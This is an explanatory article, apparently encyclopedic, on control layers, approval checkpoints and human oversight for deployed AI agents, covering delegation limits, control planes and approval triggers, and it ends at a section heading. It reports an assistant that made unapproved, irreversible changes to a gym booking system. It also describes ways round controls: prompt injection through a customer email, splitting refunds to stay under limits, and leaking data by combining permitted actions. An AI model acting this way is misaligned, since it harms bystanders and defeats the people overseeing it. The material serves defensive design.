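# AI Control Systems and Human Oversight as a Condition of Full-Scale Deployment

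## What is a control system for AI?

A control system for AI consists of the enforced limits, approvals, monitoring and stop mechanisms that an organisation applies to AI software that acts by itself. It includes people, rules and procedures as well as technology. Autopilots, infusion pumps and factory robots have long had equivalents. Office AI hardly seemed to need one while it only wrote text for people to read, because a wrong answer had no effect until somebody acted on it. Companies now run AI agents that send emails, change records or make payments themselves. Some security specialists, market analysts and public bodies argue that such agents need a control system before they move from trial to full-scale use.

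"AI control" here means the governance of deployed systems. The term is also the name of a research field on models that may work against their operators.

### Agents, tool calls and pilots

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it among today's suppliers too. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system finishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom define an agent by its components: a large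 language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The control problem arises because designers intend the agent "to operate without continuous human intervention".

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it must write a request to another program. This request, called a tool call, names a tool and supplies the values the tool needs. For example, an agent paying an invoice might name the payments tool and give a supplier, an account number and a sum. The software around the model then runs the tool. Because the request comes before the action, other software can read it first and change, hold or refuse it.

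A pilot is a trial with few users, limited access and limited consequences. Full-scale deployment, also called production deployment, means routine use on live systems at the volume the organisation intends. Access and reliance tend to grow with volume, and the six agencies give a hypothetical example of the risk this creates. A company uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's permissions, then rewrites contracts and approves payments, which look normal in the audit logs because a trusted agent carried them out.

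The agencies mainly recommend least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. When it presented the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also told organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. A staged rollout widens an agent's access, autonomy or volume step by step as evidence accumulates.

A real case from August 2026 had much lower stakes. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. It made unapproved changes in the gym's live booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The only loss was a place in a queue, but the person who lost it had nothing to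 do with the agent. Agents working in live systems can affect outsiders in this way, a risk that a closed trial largely avoids.

Few companies have deployed AI at full scale. Most large firms are pursuing AI agents, but almost none have achieved their ambitions for them, according to *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* by Forrester, a market research firm that advises technology buyers.

### From doing the task to reading the log

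Programming shows how direct human control shrinks. A programmer used to type each command herself. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, she describes what she wants. By default, the agent originally asked for her approval before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This made her a human in the loop, meaning that the action waited for a person's approval. Each request was an approval checkpoint, a defined point at which an agent must stop until a person decides.

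In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated classifier examines each tool call, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lets the rest go ahead. This makes the programmer a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while she can watch and intervene. Experienced users had already been moving towards this kind of oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often.

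In the last stage, nobody is watching the agents as they work. At the company Nuro, agents in auto mode do research overnight, and engineers find finished code changes in the morning. The engineers can still reject the code, but they can only read the record of the commands the agents have already run.

Anthropic's reason for the change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, was therefore about 3%. When the agent presented a whole plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39%. Anthropic concludes that many people click through single prompts by reflex. That would fit automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that is usually right. The 97% figure is not enough to establish this. It comes from a company reporting on its own product, and most prompts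 probably concern safe, routine commands (as Anthropic concedes), which a careful reviewer would approve too.

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, turned this progression into a scale of five user roles. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant provides expertise and preferences to an agent that leads. An approver is contacted only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale and calls for stricter governance at each higher level.

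A role on this scale specifies when a person may act, but it indicates much less about whether the person understands the situation well enough to act sensibly. Manheim and Homewood (2025) think this gap causes most of the known failures of autonomy scales, and their paper, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divides the subject differently.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish between control and oversight, which people usually conflate. Control is part of running the system and prevents failures before or during operation. Oversight means either detecting, reviewing or correcting failures afterward, or setting the rules for control at the policy level. For example, a programmer who refuses a command is exercising control, while an engineer who reads the night's log the next morning is exercising oversight.

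Their plainest example of control is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers define its limits in advance and program them in. This works because the engineers know the whole system and can write down the situations in which the limits must hold. Where they cannot, control depends on a person's judgement in real time. The six agencies list the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the things that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems, and engineers cannot write a complete list of limits for a task that is not fully described.

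Whether an activity is control or oversight depends on more than its timing. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses, comes early but counts as oversight because finding a flaw does not remove it. An anomaly alert is also oversight, since the person who receives it still needs a control, such as a way to halt the system, to act on it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only when it is backed by a control. Oversight that only corrects failures depends on somebody noticing them while they are still easy to undo. Banks can tolerate catching some fraud late because they can often reverse the transfer.

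The boundary between control and oversight also depends on how the system is defined. On an automated production line, for example, a human inspector at the end may reject defective goods. If the system includes only the machines, the inspector is correcting their output afterwards, which is oversight. If it also includes the inspector, the same work is control, because the system never releases the defective goods. Manheim and Homewood treat this choice as a management decision with practical effects and want organisations to document it. A company whose AI agent prepares payments for a clerk to release faces the same choice.

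The EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, the OECD's AI principles and several ISO standards rely on control, oversight or both, but Manheim and Homewood find that these terms are unclear, inconsistent or disputed across this material. They argue that EU legislators assumed human oversight works and left standards bodies to say what would make it meaningful. The confusion is older than AI. Manheim and Homewood cite Cullen and Brennan's review of research on company boards, which found definitions that used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably.

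*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in writing about AI "loss of control", much of which never defines control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is far broader than Manheim and Homewood's definition. By that standard, a company could approve every tool call and still not be in control if the agent's work had stopped serving the company's purposes. The narrower distinction matters more to someone who has to comply with a rule, because "human oversight" of payments could mean that a person can stop a payment or that a person reads about it the following week.

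### Control layers and control planes

Advocates of such systems use several names for them. Rahul Parwani uses "control layer" in *From Guardrails to Governance* (2026), a March article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He argues that guardrails, the filters that screen what a model reads and writes, check only language, and that an agent also needs something that checks its actions. His control layer sits between the agent's reasoning and its tool calls and examines four things: which tools the agent can reach, which operations it may perform with them, what range of values is acceptable, and under what conditions the action may go ahead at that moment. For the invoice, it would check whether the agent may use the payments system, whether it may make payments as well as look things up, whether the sum is within its limit, and whether the current user and system state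 permit a payment now. Parwani accepts that guardrails alone may be enough for a small pilot, but not for a production deployment.

Any control layer can break down. A system that fails closed refuses actions when the control layer or the approver is unavailable. The alternative is to let actions through unchecked until someone repairs the layer.

Forrester calls its version the "agent control plane". The term comes from networking, where the control plane decides how traffic should flow and other equipment carries it. In Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, from December 2025, the analyst Leslie Joseph lists five functions:

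- an inventory of agents, with an identity for each and a record of what it may do
- policies and guardrails that apply while agents run
- monitoring of behaviour, performance and outcomes
- tools for coordinating how agents work together
- risk, compliance and audit records

Joseph places all of this outside both the agent's own execution and the platforms on which companies build agents and fit them into business processes. That way, the means of watching and stopping an agent should still work if the agent or its platform behaves unpredictably. As precedents, he cites independent checks at Airbnb that automatically halt a product experiment when its measurements drift too far, and a JPMorgan function that validates models separately from the teams that build them. Both support the general case for independence, but neither tests an agent control plane. Joseph calls the new plane an "oversight"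 plane, although it enforces policy as agents run, which is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

The consulting firm BCG describes an "Enterprise AI Control Plane" with four components. An identity service gives each agent a traceable identity and sets its access. A registry records every agent and tool, with its owner, version and spending. Runtime policy enforcement blocks forbidden actions as they happen, so an agent missing from the registry cannot call a company system. "Golden paths" are templates with the other controls already connected, so developers get those controls without extra work. BCG also insists on a central owner with authority to enforce standards, and says the hardest part is getting people to adopt the system. These points cover some of what Parwani's software leaves out. Unlike the control layer, the control system includes the people who write the limits, answer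 the approval requests and decide to shut an agent down.

All three proposals include enforcement at the moment of action. Forrester and BCG add much inventory, monitoring and record-keeping, most of which is oversight. Consultants and analysts also disagree about where the controls belong. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders* puts them in the agent platform's control plane, while Forrester wants them outside the platform. Controls inside a platform may fail along with it, but external controls need common standards that do not yet exist, as Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) acknowledges. If a company withdraws a tool from an agent, for example, no standard format carries that order to every vendor's platform, so engineers have to build each connection by hand. Current Analysis' *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings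 Dueling Approaches* (2026) concluded in July that the market was still defining the concept.

Nearly everyone quoted on these designs sells related products or advice. Parwani is head of product for AI governance and security at Airia, according to SC Media, and Airia (2026) markets an "agentic control plane". BCG and Bain sell advice on governing agents. Forrester sells research and guidance to buyers. Its market survey for the second quarter of 2026, which Airia publicised in July, covered 33 vendors. WSO2, one of the 33, says they range from large cloud companies to makers of monitoring tools. When Forrester polled 47 vendors in February 2026, 79% recognised the control plane as a distinct product category, an unsurprising result given that these companies hope to sell control planes.

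The six government agencies, which have no product in this market, also call for strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. They advise organisations to build these into their existing security frameworks rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline.

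## How does a control layer decide whether an agent may act?

A control layer handles one tool call at a time. It identifies the agent, intercepts the call before it runs, checks it against policy, returns a decision and records the result. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes these steps in detail. A reference architecture is a template for builders, so it shows what a control layer would have to do, not what companies run today.

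In an invented example, an online shop uses AI agents to handle refunds. A manager delegates the work to a planning agent, which reads each complaint and decides what to do about it. The planning agent delegates payment to an executing agent, which calls the shop's refund tool. The manager may refund up to $1,000, the planning agent up to $500 and the executing agent up to $200.

### Identifying the agent and intercepting the call

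The executing agent needs its own identity. If it used the manager's login, the shop could not give it a lower limit than hers, and the records would show her paying refunds that she never saw. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. Under the framework, the organisation should link this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. Like BCG, IMDA also recommends a central register of agents.

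The layer must also identify the person the agent is working for. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this using the user's messages, each of which carries a cryptographic code that the gateway can verify. The agent's software must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call. The gateway ignores the software's own reports of who the user is, because an attacker who took over the software could name anyone.

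A valid token, the digital pass that software presents with a request, identifies the sender as a known system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it does not prove that the operation suits the current task, the recipient or the type of data.

Next, the agent proposes a call, such as a $340 refund on a particular order. Interception works only if the agent has no other way to reach the refund tool. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) therefore give the target system's credentials to a separate program, the connector, instead of the agent. The connector must obtain a current permission from the control layer before it makes the call. They acknowledge that their design cannot prevent actions that bypass the connector, such as a direct edit to the payments database.

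### Why ordinary access control falls short

Companies already have software that controls who may open a file or use a payment system. Tallam gives five reasons why it is not enough for agents:

- It judges one request at a time, while an agent follows a plan. A plan can break a rule that no single request breaks.
- It assumes a single requester. The shop's refund has three parties behind it, and ordinary systems typically keep only the most recent caller.
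- It states permissions in absolute terms. It has no built-in way to express that the executing agent holds the planning agent's permissions minus some of them.
- It keeps no memory of the session. An agent that has just read a confidential file gets the same answer about sending email as one that has not.
- It answers only yes or no. A company may want to shrink a request, refer it to a person or undo an action.

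This criticism fits the policy engines that many companies use today, which are stateless by design. Earlier researchers had solved parts of the problem. Macaroons, a type of credential from 2014, let a holder pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. Usage control, a model from the 2000s, allows for conditions that change while somebody is using a resource. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) call usage control the closest ancestor of their own model. They see the new difficulty as an agent choosing its requests as it goes, whereas older systems assumed trusted code had fixed the possible requests in advance. Tallam suggests keeping existing engines and wrapping new functions around them.

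Wei and Xiong also object that a permission usually names a tool, so "may send email" covers every possible email. When an agent is told to send one summary to Alice, the system can turn that instruction into a credential for sending mail and then check that the credential is valid, without ever enforcing the original restriction. They would rather have permissions specify effects, such as which data go to whom and how much money goes out.

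Tallam applies the same idea to approvals. Suppose a company requires approval for any email to an outsider. An agent could still send the same information without approval in a calendar invitation. A rule requiring approval to send outsiders information with any tool would cover both, but only if somebody had correctly listed the calendar as a tool that can send information.

### One decision, enforced in four places

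Tallam divides the work among five "planes", or areas of responsibility. The reasoning plane decides whether an agent may act. It is a program, separate from the AI model's reasoning, that applies written policy and always produces the same decision from the same inputs. For each proposed action, its inputs are the chain of people and agents behind the request, the agent's current plan, the state of the session and the decisions so far.

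The four enforcement planes carry out that decision with equipment companies already have. The network plane controls which services the agent can reach and how often. The identity plane issues short-lived credentials that carry only the permissions the agent needs. The endpoint plane checks the machine or software environment where the action will run. The data plane restricts which records the agent can retrieve.

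In most companies, each of these systems makes its own decision from partial information. A firewall has no record of the manager's delegation, and an identity system may recognise the executing agent but have no record of who sent it. An action could therefore pass all four checks and still exceed the agent's authority. Tallam proposes bringing all the information together and making a single decision from it.

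This also concentrates risk, because anyone who took over the reasoning plane would control every decision, an outcome Tallam calls catastrophic. An auditor could rerun recorded decisions and find those that do not match the policy, unless the attacker had also corrupted the records. Manheim and Homewood would class this as oversight, because it would reveal the takeover only after some of the damage was done.

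If an enforcement plane cannot do its part, the design fails closed by default, blocking the action. As an exception, low-stakes actions may proceed while a slower check finishes, and are reversed if the check fails. The shop should not use this exception for refunds, because it may be unable to recover the money.

### Seven points of intervention and six outcomes

Most existing systems check an agent's action just as it is about to happen. Tallam identifies seven points at which the reasoning plane could intervene, and illustrates them with an agent that summarises a confidential quarterly report:

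1. Plan formation. The agent plans to retrieve the report, summarise it and save a draft. The reasoning plane checks the whole plan, including a rule against reading finance documents and then writing to an externally shared folder. The draft will go to a private folder, so the plan passes.
2. Context retrieval. The data plane limits the search to finance documents that the user may read, however broad the agent's query.
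3. Tool selection. The agent chooses the document reader. The reasoning plane allows this but withdraws the agent's permission to write to external locations for the rest of the session.
4. Argument generation. The agent fills in the details of its request. The reasoning plane rewrites the request so that personal details will arrive as coded substitutes.
5. Action commit. The call is about to leave the system. This is the last point at which the layer can stop it without having to undo anything.
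6. Output return. The reasoning plane checks the report before the agent uses it.
7. Audit emission. The system seals the record of what happened.

Tallam considers the earliest point the most valuable because the layer can reject a harmful plan before any of it runs, but agent software makes that point available to outside controls least often. Action commit is always available because it coincides with the tool call, so Tallam suggests that companies with existing agents start there and add earlier points as their software permits. A company that stops at action commit would have one-seventh of the coverage and would know the least about what the agent was trying to do.

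The reasoning plane can let an action through unchanged or choose among six other outcomes. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| Outcome | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The action waits until a condition holds | A refund waits while the layer rechecks the manager's delegation |
| Escalate | A person or a more senior agent decides | A $340 refund goes to the manager |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The agent may read one order, not the customer's whole history |
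| Modify | The layer rewrites the request | A coded reference replaces a bank account number |
| Defer | The action waits for an outside event, up to a deadline | A refund waits until the warehouse confirms a return |
| Roll back | The system returns to an earlier state and reverses what it can | The shop cancels a credit on the wrong account |

Denying an action is the same as pausing it indefinitely, and pause and defer overlap considerably. Tallam gives only an informal argument that the six outcomes cover every necessary intervention. Bhadane and colleagues use seven outcomes, which are allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny and roll back. Their set has no equivalent of narrow or modify, but a control layer using it can tell an agent exactly which facts are missing.

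Rolling back an action is the hardest outcome to provide. Nobody can unsend an email, and a customer may already have spent a refund. Under Tallam's approach, the company classifies actions in advance by how far it can reverse them, and requires explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones.

### How authority shrinks along the chain

Tallam's rule for delegated authority is that an agent's effective permission is the intersection of the unexpired permissions along the chain that delegated to it. An intersection contains only what every set has in common. If K₀ is the manager's set of permissions, K₁ the planning agent's and K₂ the executing agent's, the effective set is:

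K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

All three hold a permission to issue refunds, so that permission remains in effect. A refund must also satisfy all three limits, $1,000, $500 and $200, so the effective limit is $200. If the planning agent tried to give the executing agent an $800 limit, the system would reject the delegation as malformed, because no party can pass on more authority than it holds.

Every permission must also expire no later than the permission it came from. If the planning agent's authority ends at five o'clock, the executing agent cannot issue even a $20 refund at 5:01. Tallam forbids open-ended delegation, so a long-running agent needs regular renewals, each of which leaves a record.

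The rule limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. It also addresses an old security problem, the "confused deputy", in which somebody with little authority tricks a program with more authority into acting for them. IMDA gives similar but more cautious advice that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that authorisations should generally be non-transferable. The planning agent's delegation to the executing agent would be an exception to this default.

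Dollar limits are easy to rank because $200 is less than $500, but other permissions are harder. For example, access to all customers in one country is neither narrower nor broader than access to the unpaid invoices of every customer, because neither contains the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that any system of shrinking permissions needs a way to rank them, and that each field has to work out its own.

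The intersection also sets only the maximum authority an agent can have. Tallam's chain records the authority each party held at the moment of delegation. If the shop later cut the manager's limit to $100, the executing agent could apparently keep issuing $200 refunds until its permission expired. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses this by separating the maximum authority a delegation grants from the part an agent may use right now. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers that would cancel active tokens along the whole chain after suspicious behaviour.

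Cancelling everything can be excessive when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If two managers had separately delegated to the planning agent, withdrawing one delegation would leave the other in force.

### A $340 refund from proposal to record

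Suppose a customer wants $340 back for a damaged chair. The executing agent proposes a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The connector holds the call and requests a decision from the control layer.

The layer first discards expired permissions and computes the intersection. The result includes permission to issue refunds; without it, the layer would have refused the call. The layer then checks the amount and finds that the $340 refund exceeds the $200 limit. Tallam treats a failed limit differently from a missing permission, allowing the company's policy to specify that the layer should modify, narrow, pause or escalate the call. Cutting the refund to $200 would leave the customer short before anyone had considered the complaint, so the shop's policy is to escalate to the manager.

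The manager receives the amount, the order, the evidence of damage and the reason for the escalation. Her own limit is $1,000, so she has the authority to approve. If nobody can reach her, IMDA advises denying the action by default, so the customer has to wait.

The manager's approval cannot raise the executing agent's general limit, because authority never grows along a chain. Tallam does not explain how the payment then goes through. The simplest solution is for the manager to issue a single-use permission that covers only this refund. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) takes roughly this approach and requires a valid approval token for each high-impact action.

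An approval can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000. It approves a claim for $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. Their controller records every fact behind an approval and cancels the permission if any of them changes. In the chair example, the customer's bank might reverse the original charge while the manager is deciding, and the shop would then pay twice. The connector must therefore check again immediately before payment, leaving no gap in which new information could go unnoticed.

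If the check succeeds, the refund goes through. Tallam's system produces a record for each decision, so the escalation and the payment have separate, linked records. Each contains:

- the full chain from manager to executing agent, with the permissions at each step
- the decision and the policy clauses behind it
- a report from each enforcement plane on whether it did its part
- identifiers that link the record to others from the same task
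- a cryptographic seal that exposes later changes

An investigator can use these to establish that the manager authorised the $340 and that the agent stayed within its authority. An ordinary log might record only that the executing agent made a payment.

### Limits in the tool and instructions in the prompt

The shop could instead write "never refund more than $200" in the executing agent's prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. The model would probably follow this rule most of the time. But it chooses its next step based on all the text it has received, including the customer's email. A customer might write that head office has raised the limit to $400 for loyal buyers, and the model could accept this. Attackers exploit the same weakness in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an agent will read.

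A limit in the refund tool is stronger because code compares 340 with 200 regardless of how the email is worded. Muruaga therefore concludes that an approval rule in a prompt is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces. IMDA agrees that agents may bypass or "forget" prompt-based safeguards, and adds that different users tend to write them differently. It recommends fixed system-level rules for higher-risk actions. A company can block a tool or make it read-only, and can build a required sequence of steps into the workflow so that the agent cannot skip any.

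IMDA includes a case from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the agent's limits, including a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action, blocks those beyond the limits and logs them. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot extract them from the agent. The case shows that a company can enforce a payment limit this way, but it includes no figures on how often the system correctly or wrongly blocked a payment.

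Fixed rules cannot prevent every wrong action. A fraudulent claim for $150 is within the limit, so the refund tool would pay it. Muruaga accepts the same limitation in the design, which controls what authority an agent can use but not whether a permitted action is the right one.

IMDA says a model-based check can be the most effective option for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, which can take too many forms for a list of rules to cover. The shop might use a model to estimate whether a complaint is fraudulent. Such a check can make mistakes, so IMDA recommends extra monitoring or human review wherever a safeguard is less reliable.

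The two kinds of check can work together. Bhadane and colleagues' design records a model's assessment as a value, and a fixed rule then compares that value with a threshold. The shop could send every refund with a fraud score above 0.7 to a person. The rule would apply consistently, and an auditor could see why a refund had gone to review, even if the score was wrong.

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, some systems also use a model to choose which permissions a task needs, then use cryptography to prevent later delegations from expanding them. The cryptography protects the initial choice from tampering but doesn't correct it if it was too generous.

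### When permitted actions add up to harm

Checking each call separately leaves a gap, even if the check is perfect. The executing agent could pay the $340 as two $170 refunds, each within its limit, or split it between a refund and store credit.

Tallam would tie approval to the permission to hand over anything of value, whichever tool the agent uses. This stops the agent from evading the rule by making smaller payments, but as Tallam describes it, a person would have to approve every such action, including a $20 refund. To keep small refunds automatic, the shop would need a running total for each order or customer. Muruaga's design keeps such totals, for example of irreversible actions, and each agent inherits the amount already used by the agents above it in the chain.

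Agents that work side by side create another problem. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents that each have permission for one purchase will buy two. If two executing agents checked the shop's running total at the same moment, each could find enough left for its own refund, and together they would overspend. Wei and Xiong propose reserving the money in a single indivisible step before payment, so that two agents cannot claim the same dollars.

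Actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination, even when no money is involved. For example, an agent allowed to read a confidential report and to email people outside the company could leak the report by emailing a summary to a competitor. Tallam's system withdraws the permission to send externally as soon as the agent reads the report. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations, including longer sequences, and checks each new action against what has already happened in the session. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also blocks calls that become unsafe after earlier ones, such as an unauthorised network connection after access to sensitive local data.

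These rules have gaps and can block legitimate work. A refund agent has to read customer records and then write to customers, so a blanket ban on external email after reading private data would stop it from doing its job. The shop would need a more specific rule that lets the agent send a customer's details only to that customer.

Muruaga proves that the system will block every prohibited outcome, but only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the system admits actions one at a time. An unlisted combination would pass. Muruaga also assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. If an agent saved confidential notes on Monday and sent them in a new session on Tuesday, a history that covered only Tuesday would contain nothing suspicious.

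### What Tallam measured, and what remains untested

Tallam, of the AI company Kamiwaza, wrote a reference implementation of the decision-making core and tested it on artificial cases. It computed the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission the delegator did not have. These tests do not prove that the code will always follow the rule, and Tallam leaves formal verification to future work.

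With a policy of 32 clauses, decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. A typical agent action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, so the decision would add almost no delay. These times exclude the enforcement planes, and Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential alone takes tens of milliseconds.

Another test deleted one record at random from a sealed log, 2,000 times. Each record contained a cryptographic link to the one before it, and these links exposed 88.2% of the deletions. They missed deletions at the end of the log, where no later record pointed to the missing one. When the system also certified the latest entry at intervals, it detected every deletion.

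The results on incomplete records are harder to accept. Tallam wants an investigator with only some of the records to be able to work out the limits of what an agent could have done, and wants those limits to tighten as more records turn up. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the reconstruction never left out an action the agent took. But Tallam also reports as a success that the reconstruction never shrank as evidence accumulated. Tighter limits would require it to shrink, so that part of the test does not support the property as Tallam defines it.

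Tallam simulated the agent and all four enforcement planes, and has not tested the full design with a live agent or against a standard set of attacks. No current policy language can express all the rules the design needs, and Tallam has no complete method for reversing one agent's actions when other agents have since built on them. The design also does not specify how to keep reliable records across several organisations, or how to present an escalated request so that the person does not approve it by reflex.

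## When do people step in, and how much can they review?

A control layer can hold an action until a person decides, but somebody first has to choose which actions to hold. Every checkpoint takes a reviewer's time, so a company that adds too many will slow its agents to human speed or encourage careless approvals. IMDA's framework for agentic AI gives detailed advice on this choice. Singapore launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised version calls for meaningful human oversight but acknowledges that overseeing every workflow continuously becomes impractical at scale.

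### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA draws on Feng and colleagues' five user roles but uses four levels. The last column applies these levels to the online shop whose agents handle refunds.

| Level | When a person decides | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | The manager approves each look-up, message and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as any payment; the person can also take over at any time | The manager approves every refund |
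| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The manager approves refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never during the task, though an audit may follow | The manager reads the refund records |

In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the last level can be either control or oversight, depending on whether the manager can still halt a refund.

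A single agent can also work at several levels. The refund agent may look up orders without approval but need approval for a large payment, so designers have to set the level for each type of action.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA lists four triggers for human approval:

- **High stakes:** edits to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and actions that may create legal liability.
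- **Irreversible:** permanent deletions, messages and payments.
- **Atypical:** behaviour outside the normal pattern, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **User-defined:** boundaries that individual users add, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

These triggers need interpretation. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so a literal reading would send every refund to a person, even one for $5. Its description of the third level requires approval only above a set amount, and the shop's $200 limit follows that approach. But a limit based on stakes alone would miss low-stakes actions that can't be undone. The gym-booking assistant, for example, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it, so a rule about irreversible actions would have stopped the removal.

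A trigger for atypical behaviour can catch suspicious transactions that fall within a money limit. A $150 refund is within the agent's limit, but the shop could still hold it if the customer had already received four that month or the money was going to an unfamiliar account. The shop would need records of normal behaviour to set such rules, and each rule would add to the reviewers' work.

Reasonable people may also disagree about what counts as high-stakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas classify 125 actions by a coding agent. The "cautious" persona labelled 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one labelled 87 safe. The personas were language models and Turan chose mostly hard cases, so these numbers do not measure how much human reviewers would disagree. Still, they suggest that a company should define "high-stakes" with examples.

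Software practitioners already apply similar tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. 76.6% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% over unexpected requests. Two-thirds were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. IMDA's triggers only partly cover this last test, because an ordinary action can still be unrelated to the user's request.

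Letting users set their own boundaries may save less work than it seems to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

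The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting rules. They also blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The time saving might well grow over a longer period, since users set the rules only once.

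Programmers tend to loosen their controls. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) by June 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. IMDA presents the boundaries users set as an addition to the organisation's own, which would stop users from removing the basic checks.

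### What the reviewer sees, and what happens if nobody answers

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and to state the risk clearly, instead of giving reviewers long logs or raw data. A confidence score may also help. The type of response should suit the decision. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer may want to edit an agent's plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification. In the damaged chair example, the manager might have a third option, such as offering a replacement.

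The wording of a permission request matters because many people do not read all of it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked mainly at the file name or at the command or title, so they could easily miss a warning further down. These habits are self-reported, and even a careful reader may miss an error.

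IMDA's deny-by-default rule applies when an approver is absent and when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy. Without the second condition, an agent could avoid a checkpoint by finding a method that the designers had not considered.

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar rule. Anthropic explains that after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent has no interface for asking, the system ends the process.

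Denying an action can also cause problems. A customer can usually wait for a refund, but stopping an agent halfway through a set of linked changes might leave records inconsistent. Designers can reduce this risk by placing the checkpoint before the first change.

### Two settings: coding and recruitment

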